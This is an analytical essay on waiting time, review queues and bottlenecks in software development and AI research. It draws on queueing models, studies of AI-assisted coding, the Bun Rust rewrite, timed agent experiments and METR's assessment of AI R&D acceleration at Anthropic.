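The survey listed sixteen activities, and waiting was not one of them. A developer whose code sat in a review queue for two days would have reported whatever they did in the meantime. Other studies of the working day have the same gap. *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021), which surveyed developers at one company during the pandemic, found that 51% spent more than an hour a day in meetings and 41% spent more than an hour on messages. Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2017), in *The Work Life of Developers*, avoided relying on memory by installing monitoring software on 20 developers' computers for an average of 11 working days. This gives a better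 record of what people do, but it still tracks the person rather than the task.

### Busy people and waiting tasks

Measuring how long a task waits requires following it from start to finish, which few researchers have done. In the 1990s, Bradac, Perry and Votta studied how one developer at AT&T Bell Laboratories spent 30 months on a feature of a very large software system (*Prototyping A Process Monitoring Experiment*). *Waiting in software projects* re-analyzed some of their evidence and concluded that waiting was more common at the beginning of the project. But the original study was a trial run for a larger one, covered only one developer, and used data that the researchers reconstructed afterwards.

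The ratio of working time to elapsed time is sometimes called flow efficiency. No sound published source supports a single figure for software in general, though management advice often quotes a typical value. One developer's record from the 1990s isn't enough to establish such a figure.

The ratio can be low even if nobody is ever idle. Little's law, a basic result about queues, explains why:

average number of items in progress = average completion rate × average time each item takes

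Suppose a developer finishes one change per working day and always has six changes in progress. Each change takes six days on average. If a change needs one day of work, it spends the other five waiting for a reviewer, for a test or for the developer to come back to it. The developer is busy all day and would report no waiting in a survey, even though each change spends five-sixths of its time waiting.

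The law holds for any stable process, whatever order people do the work in. It also shows that higher throughput doesn't always make each change finish sooner. If AI doubles the developer's throughput to two changes a day and the number in progress stays at six, each change takes three days instead of six. But if the developer takes on more work and keeps twelve changes in progress, each one still takes six days.

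### When a reviewer is almost always busy

Little's law doesn't explain why items wait. One reason is that work arrives irregularly and some items take longer than others. Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day. If one change arrived every tenth of a day and each took exactly a tenth of a day to review, none would wait. In practice, several changes may arrive together, or one may take much longer than expected, so others have to wait. The reviewer can't catch up by using free time from the day before.

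The simplest queueing model assumes that changes arrive at random and that review times vary randomly around their average. The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is then

1 / (changes the reviewer can handle per day − changes that arrive per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average days until reviewed | Average number waiting or under review |
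|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |

Going from 5 changes a day to 9 increases the reviewer's work by 80%, but each change takes five times as long to get through review. At 10 a day, the queue grows without limit. A team that used AI to double its output from 5 changes a day to 10 could therefore overwhelm a review process that had seemed to have plenty of spare capacity.

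This kind of wait is much easier to remove than the run time of an experiment. When 9 changes arrive each day, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average wait from one day to about an eighth of a day. Review queues come from a shortage of reviewers, and AI could supply more of them.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of what happens to review when AI writes much more code. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other developers can review before someone merges it.

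The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's contribution is a factor of 1.46, based on comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Some other methods give lower estimates. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the true effect remains uncertain.

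The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

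The logs also record how long changes took from the first saved version of the code to the merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written human comments took more than about 63 hours. This threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, the threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped careful human review. These times include work as well as waiting and describe only the slowest changes, so they don't measure the average wait.

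Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, although they didn't go through more rounds of revision. Both this difference and the slower reviews fit the queueing model, so human review was a real constraint. But the company still doubled its output because it could send work around human review, which counts against treating the wait for reviewers as fixed.

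It is less clear what the company gave up. The share of pull requests that it merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers caught the same mistakes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, which may appear much later. A company could find out by randomly assigning low-risk changes to be merged with or without human review, then comparing how many failures each group had caused a year later.

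Review also can't fully explain the size of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. If the review queue were the only limit, the age of the code should matter little, unless older code also takes longer to review. AI may be less useful in old code, in which case cognition is the limit there.

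There are signs of less thorough review elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The paper suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but longer changes could also explain the drop. At the company with the doubling target, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which would cut comments per line by 43% even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each change as before.

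### Much more code, slightly more releases

Merged changes must still be released before anyone can use them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through several stages of production. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared their later activity. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from line autocompletion to agents that work alone.

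| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two inputs start out equally important, as in the earlier example of research labor and compute, even unlimited AI output would raise the result of one stage by only 26%.

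The elasticity does not provide separate evidence for the bottleneck, however, because the researchers estimated it from the same shrinking gains that it is meant to explain. Several other explanations fit those gains too:

- AI may write longer code for the same job, in which case some of the increase in lines was never additional output.
- Each release may contain more. A team that publishes a new version every month can put three times as many improvements into it and still count one release.
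- Developers may use AI for experiments and personal projects that they never intended to release.
- Releases may come later than the code, so some of the increase may not have appeared yet.

None of these requires a longer queue. The study counts outputs and doesn't measure how long each piece of work waited between stages, so it can't show whether review or release is the slow step. The largest drop in the table, from lines to files, comes before anyone asks for a review. A more direct test would record when each change was written, reviewed, merged and released, to show which interval grew after developers adopted AI.

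Users may be another limit. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. They can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people need time to find them. Faster development would not shorten the time it takes to find an app worth making or the time users take to discover it.

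### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI to finish in 11 days a job that he estimated would have taken three people about a year. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. He wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which developers have to manage memory by hand, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was working for the company that makes Claude when he wrote this account.

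Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Sumner watched the results and changed the workflows when something went wrong.

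The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating the code took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Roughly the last six days were spent getting the full test suite to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor. So even if the AI had translated the code instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days.

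Some of that remaining time went to waiting for machines. Slow builds matter more as AI gets faster. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* gives no data on how common 30-minute builds are, but an example shows how much they would matter. If a change needs four attempts, and a person spends 30 minutes on each before a 30-minute build, the change takes four hours. With an AI that spends one minute on each attempt, it takes just over two hours. Also cutting the build to five minutes brings the total down to 24 minutes.

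Sumner shortened these waits in several ways. He divided the program into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster, and split the Linux tests into 60 pieces that ran at the same time. He also had the compiler list about 16,000 errors before the agents began to fix them, and didn't let agents run the compiler after each repair. If each repair had needed its own one-minute check, run one at a time, the checks alone would have taken 11 days. Sumner also caused some waits by accident when he forgot to raise the speed limit on the machine's disk, so a single slow search could freeze all the agents for minutes.

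The project avoided many of the usual waits for people. Nobody had to ask customers what to build or agree on a design, because the new program was supposed to behave exactly like the old one. The AI reviewers were available immediately. Sumner could decide on his own to merge the result, and did so after the tests passed and he had checked parts of the code by hand. A new product would require more decisions about what to build and how to design it, and a company with stricter rules would require more approvals.

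The existing test suite explains part of the speed. It contained more than a million checks, and because it was written in TypeScript, it worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Without it, people would have had to read a million new lines of code or write the tests first. But a human team would have had the same tests, and Sumner still expected it to need a year. The tests kept verification from becoming the bottleneck, while the AI translated and repaired the code far faster than people could. It also helped that the original code was a detailed specification and that agents could translate its 1,448 files largely in parallel.

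Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) that the tests missed, all since fixed. One came from a line of code that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust removed the line from the version meant for users but kept it in the version for developers, so the feature failed only for users. To measure how much the test suite contributed, a team could repeat such a port with half of the tests hidden from the agents, then count the hidden tests that fail and record how long people take to find the causes.

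There was also a wait after the merge. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, 34 days after the merge. On 19 July, 66 days after the merge, Willison (2026) noted that Bun had still published it only as a test version, not as a regular release. The AI made the path to the merge about 33 times as fast. If a version written by people would also have needed at least 66 days between merging and release, the AI made the path to a regular release at most 5.6 times as fast. Some of those weeks went to security reviews and further improvements, so the team may have chosen to wait longer than it had to.

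### Which waits disappear with the people

Many engineering delays happen because someone is waiting for a person who is asleep, in a meeting or busy with other work. These delays could almost disappear if an AI did that person's job, since another copy could start at once and work through the night. The same applies to queues for routine review, as long as the company has enough chips to run the AI reviewers and accepts their judgment.

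The time people spend explaining things to each other would shrink but not disappear. Sumner could give every agent the same written guide and correct a workflow for all of them at once. But the agents still got in each other's way. Within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, one agent set aside unsaved work in the shared folder, another brought it back, and then an agent ran a command that discards unsaved changes. Sumner had to stop the workflow, forbid those commands, and divide the agents among four separate copies of the code.

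Even if AI replaces the people involved, waits for builds, tests and experience with real users remain, because people don't cause them. Approval by someone who is legally or commercially responsible also remains, unless the company or its regulator decides that an AI may give it. Replacing only some of the people can save very little time. If three people review a change at the same time and each takes a day, automating two of the reviews saves almost nothing, because the third still takes a day. If the three approvals happen one after another, automating two cuts the wait from three days to about one.

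A company can still keep human judgment without a long queue by sending people only the changes that need it. Suppose AI agents produce 100 changes a day, and AI reviewers pass 5% of them to a human who can review 10 a day. The human receives five changes a day, and each takes an average of 0.2 days to get through human review, including the wait. If the agents then produce 190 changes a day and the share stays at 5%, the human receives 9.5 a day and the average rises to two days. To keep the wait short as output grows, the company has to add human reviewers, help them work faster or let the AI make a larger share of the decisions.

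## Timed experiments on people and AI agents

Records of ordinary work show where the time went, but not what would have happened with faster tools or more hours. Researchers can test that in an experiment by setting a time limit or by measuring how long similar tasks take under different conditions.

### Developers with and without AI

The best-known trial is now out of date, because it tested the AI tools of early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the research organization METR asked 16 developers to list real tasks from software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers described the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to split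 the work into more pieces or write longer code could not inflate the results.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%.

Waiting for the AI explains little of the slowdown. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, developers who could use AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output and about 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. If the AI had answered instantly and nothing else had changed, the tasks would still have taken about 14% longer than without AI. Unreliable output is a likelier cause. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they were working on large projects that they already knew very well.

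The trial measured working time as the developers reported it, including time spent on any revisions after review. It left out the time a finished change spent waiting for a reviewer, so it can't show how much sooner or later a change was ready to use.

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

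Another problem in the follow-up was that some developers worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking, and the agent works alone for an hour in between. The task is four times as fast in terms of the developer's attention, but takes 25% longer from start to finish. A trial meant to measure the pace of a project has to record both.

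### More hours for the same agent

METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of seven machine-learning engineering problems, compared AI agents with human experts under time limits. The agents did better than the experts on small budgets of time or money and worse on large ones. People kept finding improvements, but an agent's score rose quickly and then flattened, so giving it four times as many hours did not make its work four times as valuable.

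The agents of 2024 are out of date, but newer ones can also level off. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) followed 101 runs of an agent on one machine-learning task. The average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two independent six-hour runs scored about 57.6, with the same total agent-hours as one twelve-hour run and half the elapsed time. A second attempt helped more than a longer one, at least on a task where the score shows which attempt is better. The comparison is imperfect because the agents had planned for twelve hours and might have paced themselves differently with a six-hour deadline.

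*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) varied the time limit and found that single attempts improved as it rose. But when several attempts shared six hours and only the best one counted, raising the limit above about three hours per attempt improved the result little. Even agents told to use as much of a 12-hour limit as possible stopped much earlier on average.

METR explains the flattening by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, and then more time doesn't help. A second run of the same agent mostly finds the same apples, so it doesn't double the gain. If that is right, a longer deadline won't help the agent find what is beyond its reach, and faster experiments would only make it level off sooner at the same point.

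### Six days for an open research question

All of these tasks have a score that a computer can check, but much research does not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two research questions without such a score, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked people who had written the paper to review the result as they would a conference submission. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

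Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus separate credit for chips. The agents had five days to work, and the organizers added a sixth. They did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software around the model. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The reviewers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to badly chosen data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments.

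Neither agent was short of time. The first had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The second considered six approaches and dropped them all within about 14 hours, based on small tests. It spent the roughly 110 hours left before the original deadline on a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Automated reviews kept finding serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

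Waiting for experiments did not force these choices, because the agents had time to try several ambitious ideas one after another. The longest test that Kirgis and colleagues describe took nine hours on three chips, and 16 tests of that length would fit into six days if run in sequence. The agents may even have avoided waits by choosing small, quick experiments where a good researcher would have accepted a slow one. If so, agents with better judgment would spend more of their time waiting.

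Money can also run out before time does. When the organizers repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It had spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began to test one at a larger scale. The agent's paper had many of the same faults.

Two questions are a very small sample. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate were right and the two results were independent, both papers would fail about half the time. The rejections are therefore some evidence that such agents don't nearly always succeed, but very weak evidence that they never do. The logs are better evidence than the scores, because they show directly that the agents had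 time left over and how they spent the time they used.

The results call for caution for other reasons too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same research questions in their own way. The original researchers had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power, and no human team was given the same six days for comparison. Some of the organizers are publicly skeptical of rapid self-improvement, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The organizers also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They believe more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults, but they didn't test this.

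In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the organizers apply Amdahl's law to judgment, with open-ended research as the part AI may fail to speed up. They leave open whether that part is on the critical path of AI progress, since a company may get far by improving things it can measure. A useful next test would have a human expert choose the research directions and leave the rest to the agents. If experiments then took up most of the project's time, waiting would be the next limit after judgment.

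### An experiment that became 33 times shorter

The NanoGPT speedrun is almost the opposite kind of task, because contestants compete only on time. They train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss falls to 3.28, and the fastest training program holds the record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time by a factor of about 33, from about 45 minutes to under two.

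Contestants test an idea by adding it to the training program and running it, so each test takes as long as a training run. At 45 minutes per run, one machine could complete 32 tests a day. At the 85.56 seconds of record 78, it could complete about 1,000. In the earlier expression *n* × (*t* + *w*), the research itself reduced *w*, without requiring faster chips. Anyone who used the 2024 run time to estimate how long 1,000 successive tests would take would have predicted a month instead of a day.

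A developer of the largest models can't count on the same effect. Gundlach finds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that almost all of the algorithmic gain came from needing less computation for the same result. The speedrun fixes the quality of the model, so every saving shortens the run, but AI companies have mostly used such savings to train better models. The speedrun is therefore better evidence about the wait for a result of fixed quality, such as a small test of a new method, than about the time it takes to train the largest models.

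Much of the improvement also came from contestants using ideas that other people had already developed. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. A field without such a stock of existing ideas could not shorten its experiments as quickly.

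Shorter runs don't shorten every test equally, because it takes many runs to distinguish a small improvement from chance. One early record cut the time by about 30%, which a few runs could confirm. When METR later checked solutions with much smaller claimed gains, it ran each one more than 40 times. On a single machine, 40 runs of 85.56 seconds take 57 minutes, longer than one run at the start of the contest. But the runs are independent, so 40 machines could finish them in about a minute and a half.

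### What people and agents paid for each improvement

In July 2026, METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare people with agents. It estimated that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by an AI model. The figure is very uncertain, but it stayed surprisingly stable while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. Halving the length of the experiment did not noticeably reduce the labor needed for an improvement.

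One explanation is that waiting was never the main difficulty. The contestants said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and one told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". They often tested on a single chip, and one ran experiments mostly one after another to save money. Another explanation is that ideas became harder to find about as fast as tests became quicker. The estimates count hours of work, not calendar time, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

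METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on record 78. For each agent, it calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same gain. An agent is the better value only below its horizon. The horizons ranged from zero, for two older models whose apparent gains were only noise, to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human labor, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test did not include the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

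METR also shortened the agents' waits between experiments. In earlier versions, each agent had one machine with eight chips. In the final version, each had four machines and could keep working while several experiments ran. The agents then spent money on reasoning about twice as fast. METR calls this observation anecdotal and doesn't report that progress doubled. An agent that reasons more per hour gets through its ideas sooner, but it may still reach the same plateau.

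### How long agents wait for their own experiments

In the 2025 trial, developers spent 4% of their time waiting for AI. When AI agents run the research, they can spend most of their time waiting for experiments. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that worked for 104 hours on improving models after their main training. They spent 87% of the session time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning, so instant reasoning would have shortened the sessions by less than 4%. In a ten-week project described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), training runs and waiting in a queue for chips took about 90% of the time, and the agent's own activity took about 10%.

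These figures support the weak form of the claim, but they don't separate latency from a shortage of chips. The figure for the ten-week project combines the two. More chips would have shortened the queue, but they would have shortened the training runs only if the runs could use them.

Faster experiments also may not produce better research, even when agents spend most of their time waiting for results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that experiments took up 67 to 83% of the time agents needed to produce a paper. When the researchers repeated eight projects on faster chips, the papers' average score fell slightly, by 0.24 points. As in the shadow evaluations, something other than computing seems to have limited quality.

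Some of the waiting comes from poor planning. *ComputeWise* (2026) scores agents by the wall-clock time they need to reach a correct answer. One agent answered correctly and kept its chips busy 93% of the time, but took 19 hours. Keeping chips busy does not make an agent fast if many runs are unnecessary. A remedy tested on five models removed more than 80% of the extra time. Running more jobs at once does not always help. *ComputeWise* cites another team whose tool for parallel jobs made agents' results worse.

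### Varying the chips, the agents and the run time

Several tests in 2026 changed one or more of the inputs. *AutoScientists* (2026) kept the same team of agents and ran its experiments on one, two or four chips. With four chips, the average time per experiment fell by a factor of 2.18. By Amdahl's formula, about 28% of the original time did not shrink, which would limit the speedup to 3.6-fold with any number of chips. Each experiment trained for only a few minutes, so the fixed part was mainly the agents' reasoning and data handling. The extra chips raised throughput, but the result is not evidence that they lowered latency.

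SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, reports a larger effect. An agent with 16 chips took about 8 hours to reach a loss that would take about 72 hours to reach on one chip. The parallel search used about 78% more total computing. Each experiment ran for five minutes, so at most 96 rounds could run one after another in 8 hours, compared with 864 in 72 hours. If the comparison is right, at least eight-ninths of the experiments in the slower search did not have to wait for the previous one. But SkyPilot simulated the 72-hour search instead of running it, and it has a commercial interest in parallel computing.

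*AIRA_2* (2026) comes closest to varying the number of agents over a fixed time. It followed one, two, four and eight agents for 72 hours and fitted a formula to their scores. The formula assumes that performance becomes perfect with either enough agents or enough time. It may predict scores well within the tested range, but it can't show whether agents can replace time, because it already assumes they can. The number of chips also appears to have grown with the number of agents, so the effect of extra agents is mixed with that of extra compute.

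*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) varied how long each experiment ran. Each of four searches had 20 chip-hours to find the smallest language model that met a fixed standard. One search trained 60 candidates for 20 minutes each, and another trained 12 for 100 minutes each. The search with the shortest runs found a model with 123,272 parameters, while the smallest from the other three had about 3.2 million. The longer runs produced larger models that were much better than the standard required. The researchers warn that they can't attribute the difference to run time, since the number of candidates, the programs explored and the quality of the models also changed.

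### An experiment that would isolate latency

None of these tests isolates the effect of waiting time. Either adding agents also added chips, or lengthening the runs also changed what the experiments could find. Trammell's proposed experiment would vary group size but not waiting time.

A better design would start with a task that has a clear score and quick experiments, such as the speedrun. The organizers would run each experiment normally, hold back the result for a chosen time, and count the chips as occupied until they released it. This would let them change the run time without changing any experiment's result. The table gives four settings for a one-day test. It ignores the agents' thinking time, so the last two columns are upper limits.

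| Setting | Agents | Experiments at once | Minutes until a result | Results per day | Successive rounds per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick results, little compute | 1 | 1 | 9 | 160 | 160 |
| Slow results, more compute | 1 | 10 | 90 | 160 | 16 |
| Quick results, more compute | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Slow results, more compute, more agents | 10 | 10 | 90 | 160 | 16 |

The first two settings give the agent the same number of results, but in the first it can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Any difference in progress between them is the value of getting results sooner. If the agent did equally well in both, latency would hardly matter for this task, and more chips could make up for slow experiments. Comparing the first setting with the third would show the value of compute at the same latency. Comparing the second with the fourth would show whether ten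 agents plan a slow set of experiments better than one agent does. A fifth setting could replace the ten agents with one that reasons ten times as fast.

The agents should know the deadline and the delays in advance. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, notes that someone with a week to work follows a different strategy from someone with a day. An agent's score one day into a week-long run therefore can't replace the score from a one-day run. The organizers should also record how long each agent takes to reach a fixed score, because agents with similar final scores can differ greatly in that time. They would need to repeat each setting many times, since single runs vary so much.

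A test can simulate long delays without taking long to run. When an agent has nothing to do until a result arrives, it can stop, and the organizers can move its clock forward. With experiments that really take 85 seconds, they could simulate a project in which every result takes a week and finish it in days. *ComputeWise* uses no real chips, which made hundreds of trials affordable, but an agent in such a benchmark can only run experiments whose results the designers can supply or simulate. The speedrun allows any idea that fits into the training program, but only at small scale. Simulated waiting also leaves out the failures and surprises of a run that really takes a week.

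## Evidence from inside AI companies

The timed experiments gave one developer or a few agents a task that someone else had chosen. An AI company works on thousands of tasks at once, and its pace depends on all of them and on the waits between them. Only the companies have full records of that pace, but in 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders access to some of its records.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

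From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's public report is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount, code and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

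METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is the rise in the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

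METR measured progress per calendar year, so the result already includes all time spent waiting for a run, a reviewer or a new model. This counts against the strong form of the claim about waiting time, because if waiting had already determined Anthropic's pace in 2025, help with thinking and coding should not have come close to doubling it. But this argument holds only if the pace really rose and AI caused the rise.

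The size of the rise is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also warns that the index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

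Anthropic's own estimates are similar. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

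These estimates all come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's researchers did change their minds, which is some evidence for the estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, who devised the slow-corporation comparison, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

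### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. More experiment compute could still be a cause, since a company can add it without making its main training runs larger.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more chips for testing them. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

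software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

In this model, making progress 1.9 times as fast requires a 3.2-fold rise in effective research labor if experiment compute stays the same. If labor and compute rise together, each has to rise only 1.9-fold, and labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a log scale. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

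His argument rests on Anthropic's incentives rather than a record of how many chips its researchers received. But Denain and Wu's spending figures showed that experiment compute is a large enough expense to matter. Epoch AI had earlier found that OpenAI also used most of its 2024 research compute for work other than final training runs. If AI caused only 44% of the extra progress, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast (1 + 0.44 × 0.9), and the case against the strong form would be weaker.

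Tadepalli's explanation, if correct, would also be evidence about latency, because extra chips speed up progress only if researchers have experiments that can run in parallel. If more experiment compute produced much of the acceleration, a good part of Anthropic's research was limited by a shortage of chips, not just by the time long runs take.

### What the review covers about waiting

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It named algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data as possible limits, but not waiting time. A severe wait for experiments might have appeared under algorithmic progress, since it would delay new methods, but METR's finding does not separate the run time of experiments from the number of chips they need.

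A company that runs out of useful data may stop improving its models, but one whose experiments take a month can keep improving them indefinitely at a limited pace. METR could therefore be right that nothing will prevent further progress, even if latency soon limits how much that progress can speed up.

METR has little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the team's understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has to rely heavily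 on METR's judgment about the part of the assessment most relevant to waiting time.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and first author of the paper on batch sizes, defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks".

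The published version contains one clue about elapsed time. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models under the codenames METR received. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. It was therefore finishing a model every month or two, much more often than the six-month delay Burtsev assumed in his calculations would suggest.

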